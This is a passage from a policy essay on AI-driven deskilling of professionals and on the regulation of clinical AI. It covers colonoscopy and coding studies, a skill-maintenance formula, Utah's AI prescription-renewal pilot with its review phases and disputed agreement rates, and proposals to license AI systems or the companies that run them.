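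At these centers, doctors with AI did not find adenomas more often than the same group of doctors had without it. This is also relevant to a common reply to worries about lost skill, which one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the drop but see it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors who leave the spotting to AI may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe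 only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. That is a large exception, because spotting adenomas without AI is the skill that seems to have declined. Nobody measured whether the doctors improved at anything else.

In a reply published with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers wrote that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. They also pointed out that randomized trials usually compare colonoscopies done with and without AI by the same doctors. If using AI makes those doctors worse without it, such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI.

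### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

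| Share of colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not directly contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is closer to the situation hospitals should worry about, in which a doctor who uses AI every day may suddenly have to work without it when the system fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit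 from AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

The trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group's last phase came on average about a year and a half after its first, so skill gained through ordinary practice may have hidden some loss. The count left out polyps under 5 millimeters.

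Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI, and that doctors who were already good at detection kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as reassuring. But three years of practice could also have hidden a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill, and treats such evidence as a signal that needs better testing. Brief or partial loss seems plausible, but nobody has shown that experienced doctors lose skill permanently.

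### Learning a job that the AI already does

Newcomers are easier to study because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asking 52 mostly junior programmers to write code with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, that group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. The AI group finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

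How programmers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it write the code mostly scored below 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. The researchers did not assign these habits, so more curious or capable people may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after a short task, and a 17-point gap measured then might shrink or grow over a year on the job. Anthropic, which published the study, sells AI coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

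Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, cites a similar experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people did better on a skill-building task while they had AI but kept no advantage once they worked without it.

Newcomers also have to be hired before they can learn on the job. Bauer cites payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to others, and about 20 percent among software developers. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap for the most exposed jobs at 19 percent. Employers may have cut junior jobs for other reasons too, and the figures measure employment, not skills.

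### Each firm saves, and all firms lose

Lovett argues that firms could use up the supply of experts without any firm intending to, much as herders who share a pasture can overgraze it. Suppose 100 law firms in a city hire experienced lawyers from the same pool. Training a junior lawyer costs a firm $100,000 more than having AI do the junior's work. Once trained, the lawyer is worth $500,000 to the city's firms, split evenly because she may end up working for any of them. A firm that trains one fewer junior saves $100,000 and loses only $5,000, its share of that lawyer's value. If all 100 firms do the same, each saves $100,000 but loses $500,000. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds whenever the firm that pays for training gets only a small part of the benefit.

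The damage would also be hard to see at first, because the experts whom firms already employ would keep catching the AI's mistakes.

Lovett limits the argument to occupations where AI does the work beginners learn from, school cannot replace that work, and firms hire from a shared pool of workers. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners there learn largely through hands-on work. Lovett predicts that a profession will lose its expertise, but does not claim that this has already happened. However, Lovett treats it as established that people who perform well with AI may lack the same ability without it, relying on the Polish colonoscopy study. That study is too uncertain to establish this alone, although the experiments with learners support the same conclusion.

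The argument also leaves out trainees, who gain from training too and might pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages. Medical students already pay for much of their own training. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise and more people would have a reason to train. But this would work slowly, because an expert may need ten years to develop. Few 22-year-olds can afford a long unpaid apprenticeship or predict which skills AI will still lack when they finish.

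Licensing boards can require work experience, a tool that other occupations lack. US states generally require several years of supervised experience before an engineer can get a license, so a firm that wants licensed engineers in the future has a reason to employ beginners now. But the requirement is mostly about length of time, so a beginner could meet it by spending four years approving AI-generated drawings.

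### Would better AI or simulators solve the problem?

If AI became fully reliable, society would not need experts to check it. Lovett accepts this but assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight. Checking could become unnecessary before AI is perfect, because a checker who is much less accurate than the AI can add more errors than they remove. But someone would still have to establish that the AI is that accurate and notice if it gets worse, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. This might take a few hundred experts in a profession instead of tens of thousands, which is a much smaller training problem.

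Simulators could replace some of the lost practice. A trainee could read old scans with known diagnoses, including some that the AI got wrong, and find out at once whether she was right. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. This training would cost little compared with years of junior salaries, and a university or professional body could pay for it so that no single firm would have to.

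Simulation suits tasks with clear answers, such as finding a polyp. It is harder to simulate a client who leaves out the most important fact, or a building site where the ground differs from the survey. Simulators also do not guarantee that people keep their skills. Airline pilots train in them regularly, yet the Polish researchers cite a study of pilots whose manual flying had deteriorated from heavy use of automation.

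### How much practice would keep the skill?

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, uses a formula from Singh and colleagues to estimate how much work people must still do themselves. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI fails, h the rate at which people learn, and g the rate at which skill fades. Let m be the share of cases that people work through themselves instead of approving the AI's answer. The formula assumes that people learn only from cases in which the AI fails, so their skill grows by m × p × h. It fades by (1 − m) × g because of the cases they merely approve. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives:

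m = g/(hp + g)

Suppose people learn as fast as they forget, so that h equals g. If the AI fails in 30 percent of cases, people must do 77 percent of all cases by hand to keep their skill. The share rises to 91 percent if the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, and to 99 percent if it fails in 1 percent. A more reliable AI leaves people fewer failures to learn from, so they must do more work by hand, which Bauer calls the reliability paradox. A firm that followed the formula would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

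Bauer's own figures are 75 percent for software development and 92 percent for radiology. Bauer chose the rates to fit published evidence rather than estimating them from data on people's skill, and some of that evidence is weak. The rate of skill loss for radiologists draws on the contested Polish study, which is about colonoscopy. The rate for programmers draws on the fall in junior employment, which is poor evidence of how fast a programmer forgets. Lowering or raising the rate of skill loss by half keeps the radiology figure between 85 and 94 percent, so errors in these rates may matter less than the assumption that people learn only from AI failures.

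Bauer tests that assumption by letting cases that the AI got right teach something too. With h equal to g, the share of cases that people must work through becomes:

| AI failure rate | Only AI failures teach | Other cases teach half as much | All cases teach equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 77 percent | 61 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 91 percent | 65 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 66 percent | 50 percent |

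The paradox nearly disappears when other cases teach half as much, and it disappears completely when all cases teach equally.

Bauer thinks the other cases teach very little, citing the mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists mostly accepted wrong advice. But that experiment tested whether radiologists resisted bad advice in one session, not what they learned from it. It also didn't cover people who read a scan without seeing the AI's answer. Generations of radiologists learned from ordinary scans before they had AI. If a trainee works out the diagnosis herself and then learns whether she was right, it should make little difference whether an AI would also have been right. The last column is therefore probably closer to the truth for cases that people work through themselves, and the first may be closer for learning to spot the AI's particular mistakes.

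The formula also uses the share of cases a doctor does unaided, not the number. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year and does 10 percent of them unaided still practices on 1,000 scans, which may well be enough. Someone who sees 20 cases a year and does two alone probably does not get enough practice, but the formula gives the same result for both. The two colonoscopy studies do not settle whether the formula works, either. The Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI and still got worse, as the formula would predict, while the Norwegian doctors did a whole phase with AI and showed no measurable loss. The percentages are therefore not a sound basis for staffing a hospital.

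### Can a promise to pay reveal the skill?

A client cannot easily tell whether a professional still has fallback skill. An engineer who understands a report and one who only forwarded the AI's draft can deliver the same document. Bauer cites Galdin and Silbert's study of an online freelance marketplace. Before AI could write applications, a well-written one helped predict which freelancers would complete the job successfully, but afterwards it predicted almost nothing. In a simulated market where applications did not provide that information, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

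A license helps only partly, because it mainly shows what someone could do when the board issued it. Retesting could update it, and a client can also look at what a firm is willing to promise.

Suppose two firms use the same design software, which fails on 10 percent of jobs. The skilled firm's staff catch and fix 90 percent of those failures, and the other firm's staff catch and fix 30 percent. Each firm could promise to pay the client $50,000 whenever a failure reaches them. This would cost the skilled firm an average of $500 per job, and the other firm $3,500. If clients will pay $2,000 more per job for the promise, only the skilled firm gains by making it, so clients can infer a firm's skill from the promise.

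The promise becomes less informative if failures are hard to prove. If clients can prove only half of them, the average cost falls to $250 for the skilled firm and $1,750 for the other, and both firms profit from the promise. Doubling the payment to $100,000 would make it profitable only for the skilled firm again. But American courts generally treat agreed damages far above the actual loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce them, so if the typical loss is $50,000, they might not enforce the larger promise. Bauer finds no room for this kind of signal in the United States under the values chosen for the model, but some room in British and German contracts.

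Better AI also weakens the signal. If the software fails on only 1 percent of jobs, the original $50,000 promise costs the more skilled firm an average of $50 per job and the less skilled firm $350, so both will make it. Clients may not mind, since they care more about the result than about who produced it. But it would matter if the AI failed on many jobs at once, because the less skilled firm might go bankrupt before paying everyone.

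The value of a promise to pay for harm also depends on who would pay and whether they have the money. A self-employed social worker cannot credibly promise to pay for serious harm to a child. In England's NHS, a pooled scheme covers negligence claims, so patients would learn little about a hospital's staff from its promise to pay. A small promise is useless if suing to enforce it costs more than the payout.

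Contracts provide little evidence that firms use promises in this way. Bauer cites a review of 16,140 business software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Ninety-nine percent limited the seller's liability to a multiple of the fees, and 96 percent of those set the limit equal to the fees. When almost every seller makes the same promise, buyers learn nothing from it about the seller's skill. Bauer knows of no study that measures whether business buyers would pay more for a higher limit.

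## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

Utah is trying out another substitute for a license, a contract between the state and the software company Doctronic. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used an AI system to handle prescription renewals for Utah residents. A renewal, unlike a refill, needs a prescriber's fresh authorization, and until now the prescriber had to hold a license. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first of its kind in the country.

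The argument for AI renewals is access to care. All but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills may stop treatment.

### The contract

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a final text despite its title, and both sides signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time. It covers about 190 drugs, from vitamin C to antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. The list excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or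 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

In Utah's trial, the AI can renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can damage the kidneys or harm a fetus. To renew it, a patient uploads her ID and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Under the trial's agreement, she also photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, her allergies and recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she needs. The agreement's list of topics does not name pregnancy, though a question about new medical events might bring it up.

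The software must refer the patient to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, looks complex, or contains conflicting information. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

This process would probably catch the lithium, because the pharmacy database would show it. Whether it catches the kidney test depends on her answer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, who found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

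The state agreed not to enforce three sets of rules:

- The licensing division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice.
- Under the telehealth rules, the division will accept the AI's questions as a proper medical history, and Doctronic need not keep a medical record for the patient.
- The division will not discipline a clinician whose only role was to be the named prescriber on a renewal, without any contact with the patient.

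The last waiver allows something close to putting a license holder's name on work he had not supervised, which is why the two Virgin Islands engineers lost their licenses for six months. It probably does not protect a physician who reviews the case, since that physician does more than lend a name.

Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service made it harder to use. The terms disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, published in August, the terms still capped damages and required individual arbitration.

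### Three phases of review

In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review every renewal afterwards. In the third, they review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about how long the first phase lasts. The signed agreement sets it at the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and the second phase at the next 1,000, with no mention of drug classes. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first phase as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic has a similar account. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would be at least 2,250 renewals.

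The AI office can change these terms in writing, and the state treats 250 as a minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the second phase will begin only after the first has shown consistent safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

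### Is the agreement rate 91 percent or 97 percent?

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred 28 percent to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9 percent. Doctronic has cited 97 percent agreement.

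Both figures are correct. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. The 97 percent includes every renewal that either of them approved. For 1,000 cases, the published percentages would give:

| AI's decision | What the physicians thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician approved | 655 |
| | Only the second physician approved | 43 |
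| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Refer to a physician (280) | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose the second physicians were as strict as the first and would have questioned 9 of every 100 renewals. They questioned 3 of the 9 they saw, so they would also have questioned 6 of the 91 they did not see. Both physicians would then have approved only 85 in 100. The 91 percent figure is the best estimate of how often a single doctor would have signed the renewal.

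None of these figures measures the share of renewals that were safe. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient did not mention a pregnancy, the AI and the physician would both approve the renewal and count as agreeing. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first also tend to accept it. On the other hand, a physician's request for a blood test does not show that the renewal was dangerous.

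Doctronic's own physicians did this review work. The state has since started an independent review. In October, Utah journalists reported that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, were doing it. The review was still under way then, and the state does not appear to have published any findings.

The same journalists obtained more recent data, which Nonalgorithmic summarizes. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This is consistent with the earlier 72 percent only if the two figures have different denominators. Many requests probably ended before the AI reached a decision, for example because the drug was not on the list or the name on the bottle did not match. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If those 13 came from the completed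 renewals, the rate is a little over 2 percent, close to the 3 percent that neither physician approved in the first five months.

### How much safety can 250 cases prove?

Doctronic reports no adverse events. After about three months, the state reported that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident, according to its page on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These reports are more reassuring if the trial has handled many cases.

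Suppose each renewal has a chance r of causing serious harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n renewals is then (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest r still reasonably consistent with seeing no harm is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Renewals with no serious harm | 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harm | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
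|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 percent | 78 percent |
| 600 | 0.5 percent | 55 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 37 percent |

If Utah's clinics handed 100,000 renewals a year to the AI, a 0.3 percent rate of serious harm would mean 300 people harmed each year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that every harm is noticed and reported. Doctronic has to report only the harms it becomes aware of. Kidney damage may take months to appear, and a hospital doctor who treats it may not know who renewed the drug. If only half of the harms come to light, the limits double. There are also only 250 patients for about 190 drugs, so some drugs may have one patient or none. Five patients who took the same blood thinner without harm would be consistent with a harm rate as high as 45 percent.

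A more basic problem is that a physician approved every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. As with the supervised associates in England, a clean record shows only that the AI and the physician were safe together. The first phase can mainly measure how often physicians disagree with the AI. The second phase would be the first direct test of whether the AI's own decisions cause harm.

In the third phase, physicians would review only a sample of renewals, and the other patients would get their pills without that check. Sampling would be good at finding common errors but poor at finding rare ones. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000, it would make ten such errors a month. A 10 percent sample would include at least one of them in about two months out of three, and a 5 percent sample in about two months out of five.

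Results from one version of the software are also weak evidence about how a later version will perform. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait for a physician, but the system would probably also miss more problems. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in commentary described by TechTarget, warned that companies may be able to change a tool significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The AI office has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

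### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing and disciplining doctors, learned about the pilot only after it launched. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the board called on the state to suspend the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The eight physicians and three physician assistants who signed it argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

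The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, who runs the licensing division, and Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it incorporated many of their suggestions. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

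The board fixed the procedural problem in May, when all the members present, including two public members who had not signed the letter, voted to ratify it (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board to express its own concern and urge strong safeguards.

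The state had the better argument on suspension itself, since stopping the pilot would have ended the phase in which a physician checks everything. But that argument did not address the board's concern about the later phases. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program.

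By not asking the board earlier, the state missed problems with the drug list. Several licensed experts reviewed the list before the launch and removed some drugs, but members of the medical and pharmacy boards then publicly questioned several that remained. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list. It proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician at about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. It also proposed a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Doctors could see these risks without waiting for a patient to be harmed, whereas 250 uneventful renewals would probably not have revealed them.

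### What are human renewals really like?

The May memorandum mainly addressed whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to get the record, or to give the patient a free video visit with a clinician, before any AI renewal. It could require Doctronic only to recommend these steps and document why a patient declined them. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended the second.

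Its reasoning relied on a comparison with ordinary practice. In busy clinics, a covering clinician often approves queued renewal requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they do not have. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Requiring the AI to have a full record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than many humans meet.

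The office is right in principle that the AI should be compared with the options patients in Utah actually have, including no renewal at all, rather than with the board's description of how a renewal should work. If a human prescriber approves a request in 20 seconds without opening the chart, replacing that prescriber with an AI that asks 20 careful questions could make the patient safer.

The evidence for the comparison is much weaker. The office conceded that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, and it gave no error rate for human renewals. Its examples also differ from the pilot. An emergency supply is a stopgap, and the pharmacist may know the patient. A covering clinician who is worried can usually open the chart, even if many do not. The office also acknowledged that past records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

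The office also argued, mistakenly, that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a record would add little safety. The list includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes, and levothyroxine for the thyroid, all of which require periodic blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office named kidney results as relevant to metformin and proposed laboratory conditions for the blood thinners. The office was also concerned about the 22 percent of adults without a primary care provider, but they could have had the free video visit instead, which weakens its objection to the stricter option. That option would mainly have shut out people who decline both.

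Utah could settle part of this argument with an inexpensive test. It could mix a few hundred renewals that clinicians approved in ordinary practice with the AI's, and ask independent physicians with access to the full charts to judge them all without knowing which were which. The JAMA Health Forum commentary raises a problem that this test would miss. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians use an expiring prescription to get patients to come in, and then check for other problems. Even a correct renewal can therefore cause a patient to miss that visit.

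### Where the pilot stands

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026, Newsweek) reported in early November that a licensed practitioner still authorized every request. After ten months, the pilot has tested only an AI that prepares renewals for a physician to approve, and it has produced no results for the autonomous system that the state announced in January.

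Evidence of benefit is also missing. The state planned to track whether patients took their medicines more regularly, but it scheduled most of this tracking for the later phases. Its early evidence consisted of anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back for further renewals, which suggests they find the service convenient but does not show that they would otherwise have gone without their drugs.

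### What counts as a meaningful review?

On November 24, 2026, the AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

- Assistive systems draft or suggest, and nothing happens until a licensed provider decides.
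- Directive systems act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no such agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

The draft's key term is "meaningful review". Under it, a licensed provider has to judge each piece of AI advice against the particular patient's case before the patient receives it, and must be free to alter or refuse it. Spot checks do not count, and neither do checks made after the patient has the prescription or advice. It is not enough to confirm that the software worked or that the paperwork is filled in, or to let a decision take effect by default when no clinician objects. A review by someone who is overloaded, rushed or missing the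 facts needed to judge the case does not count either.

This definition addresses most of the ways checks fail. It would have ruled out the software company's silent approvals if reviewers there approved changes because they had no time to read them. The second phase of Doctronic's pilot would not count as meaningful review because physicians would check prescriptions only after they had gone out, and the third would not count because it relies on samples. The pilot could still go ahead under its agreement, but the state could no longer describe those phases as having a clinician in control. Even the first phase might not qualify, since a reviewer who cannot see a patient's kidney results may have too little information.

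Enforcement will be difficult unless someone records how long each review takes and what the reviewer could see. A reviewer who approves 60 renewals in an hour spends an average of one minute on each, which may be enough for vitamin D but not for a blood thinner.

The draft also changes who pays for mistakes. Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its decision, including the developer, could be sued for malpractice like a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would restore some of the accountability that the Doctronic agreement removed. However, when a clinician acts on wrong AI advice, the draft presumes that the care was acceptable if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught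 the error.

That protection may make clinicians less careful, because people seem to check a decision more closely when they expect to answer for it. But fear of a lawsuit also gives clinicians a reason to go along with AI warnings that look wrong. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56.3 percent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it anyway, 72.9 percent did. When the participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the figure fell to 48.8 percent. For the same reason, a renewal reviewer might send every doubtful case for more tests.

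## Should an AI system hold a license?

Utah's draft law specifies what a clinician's review of an AI's decision must involve. Older rules for medical AI also depend on a trained reader but are much vaguer about what that reader must do.

### Rules that assume a trained reader

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and must give its recommendations to a health care professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

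A program that recommends renewing lisinopril and shows a professional the patient's kidney results and the guideline could qualify for the exemption from FDA oversight. It could not qualify if it gave its answer straight to the patient. Congress in effect replaced the FDA's check with the professional's. But software can meet this condition by letting the professional see the basis for its recommendation, even if the professional never looks. The statute also does not specify which professional, so a company might design a program for cardiologists and sell it to a clinic where a newly qualified nurse reads the results.

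The FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options when only one option is clinically appropriate. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), the FDA noted in a later discussion paper on generative AI that a conversational device may start by giving information and end up telling the user what to do.

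The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires organizations that use high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Act mentions automation bias, but it sets no examination for overseers and no minimum rate at which they must catch errors. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates.

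These rules offer little help when the reader could not have judged the case alone, or when nobody reads the result. Proposals for those situations differ in which of a license's five protections (screening, training, a limit on practice, someone to punish and a second reader) they would restore, and in who would pay for mistakes.

| Proposal | Protections it would restore | Who pays when a patient is harmed |
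|---|---|---|
| License the AI, or the company that runs it | Screening, a limit on practice, and a license to take away | The company and its insurer, or the supervising clinician and hospital, depending on the version |
| Regulate the AI as a product | Screening of the software and limits on its use | Developer, hospital and clinician, each for its own part |
| License the AI's developers | Screening, training and individuals to punish | The engineer and the engineer's employer |
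| Reserve the task for people | Everything a professional license provides, but only for patients who can get a professional | The professional and the employer |
| Widen the scope of nurses and physician associates | Screening and training at the worker's own level, and someone to punish | The worker and the employer |
| Give a permit for one task with one tool | Short, narrow screening and training, a limit on practice, someone to punish and, through audits, a second reader | Whoever signs, or the signer's employer |

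### Exams and a residency for software

Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025 that regulators license AI much as they license physicians and nurse practitioners. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would first pass tests of specific skills and then complete a supervised pilot at accredited health systems, which would serve as its residency. Its license would list the functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much independence. Each hospital could restrict the system further. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, require a fix or revoke the license.

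An AI system might, for example, be licensed to renew blood-pressure drugs for adults with recent kidney results, and a hospital with unreliable laboratory records might switch it off. Licensing would be more flexible than the FDA's process, which works best for a single manufacturer's tool with one narrow task. Modern AI may combine one company's model, another's adjustments and a third's add-ons, with no clear party responsible for the whole. A license would cover the finished service and continue to apply while it is in use.

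The exam is the weak point of the plan. A licensing exam can test just a sample of what a doctor knows because people who can diagnose an unusual illness on paper can usually also notice that a patient has left something out. That link is much weaker in AI. The models that Bean and colleagues tested usually passed exam questions on the same conditions that the people using them failed to identify. The supervised pilot therefore matters more than the exam, and it would need enough patients to reveal rare errors.

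Revoking an AI system's license would also be harder than revoking a doctor's. When a board suspends one doctor, perhaps 2,000 patients have to go elsewhere. If it suspends a system that handles half of a state's prescription renewals, hundreds of thousands of people may have nowhere to go, so the board may become more hesitant to act as the system becomes more widely used.

Under this plan, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI has a restricted license or does high-risk work. Liability would move to the developer as the AI gains independence. That is reasonable if the supervisor really supervises, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep a nominal supervisor to limit its own liability.

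Bressman has since called for a centralized federal approach because state rules are diverging. By May 2026, at least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI (Penn LDI, 2026). In an interview with Penn LDI, a colleague, Bergman, proposed that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight funded by fees on developers.

### A license for the company

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, would make a company that runs clinical AI a new type of health care provider. At the highest level, the company's software could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

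An applicant would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, a named medical director and a plan for transferring patients' data if the company closes. The state would have 30 days to say whether the application is complete and 90 more to decide. If the state missed that deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional license after one of its officials swore that it met the requirements. The provisional license would last 90 days or until the state decided, whichever came first.

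An ordinary provisional license would last two years. During that time the state could cap the number of patients, limit the AI to certain conditions or areas, and require physicians to review a set number of cases. The company would then get a full license if the AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

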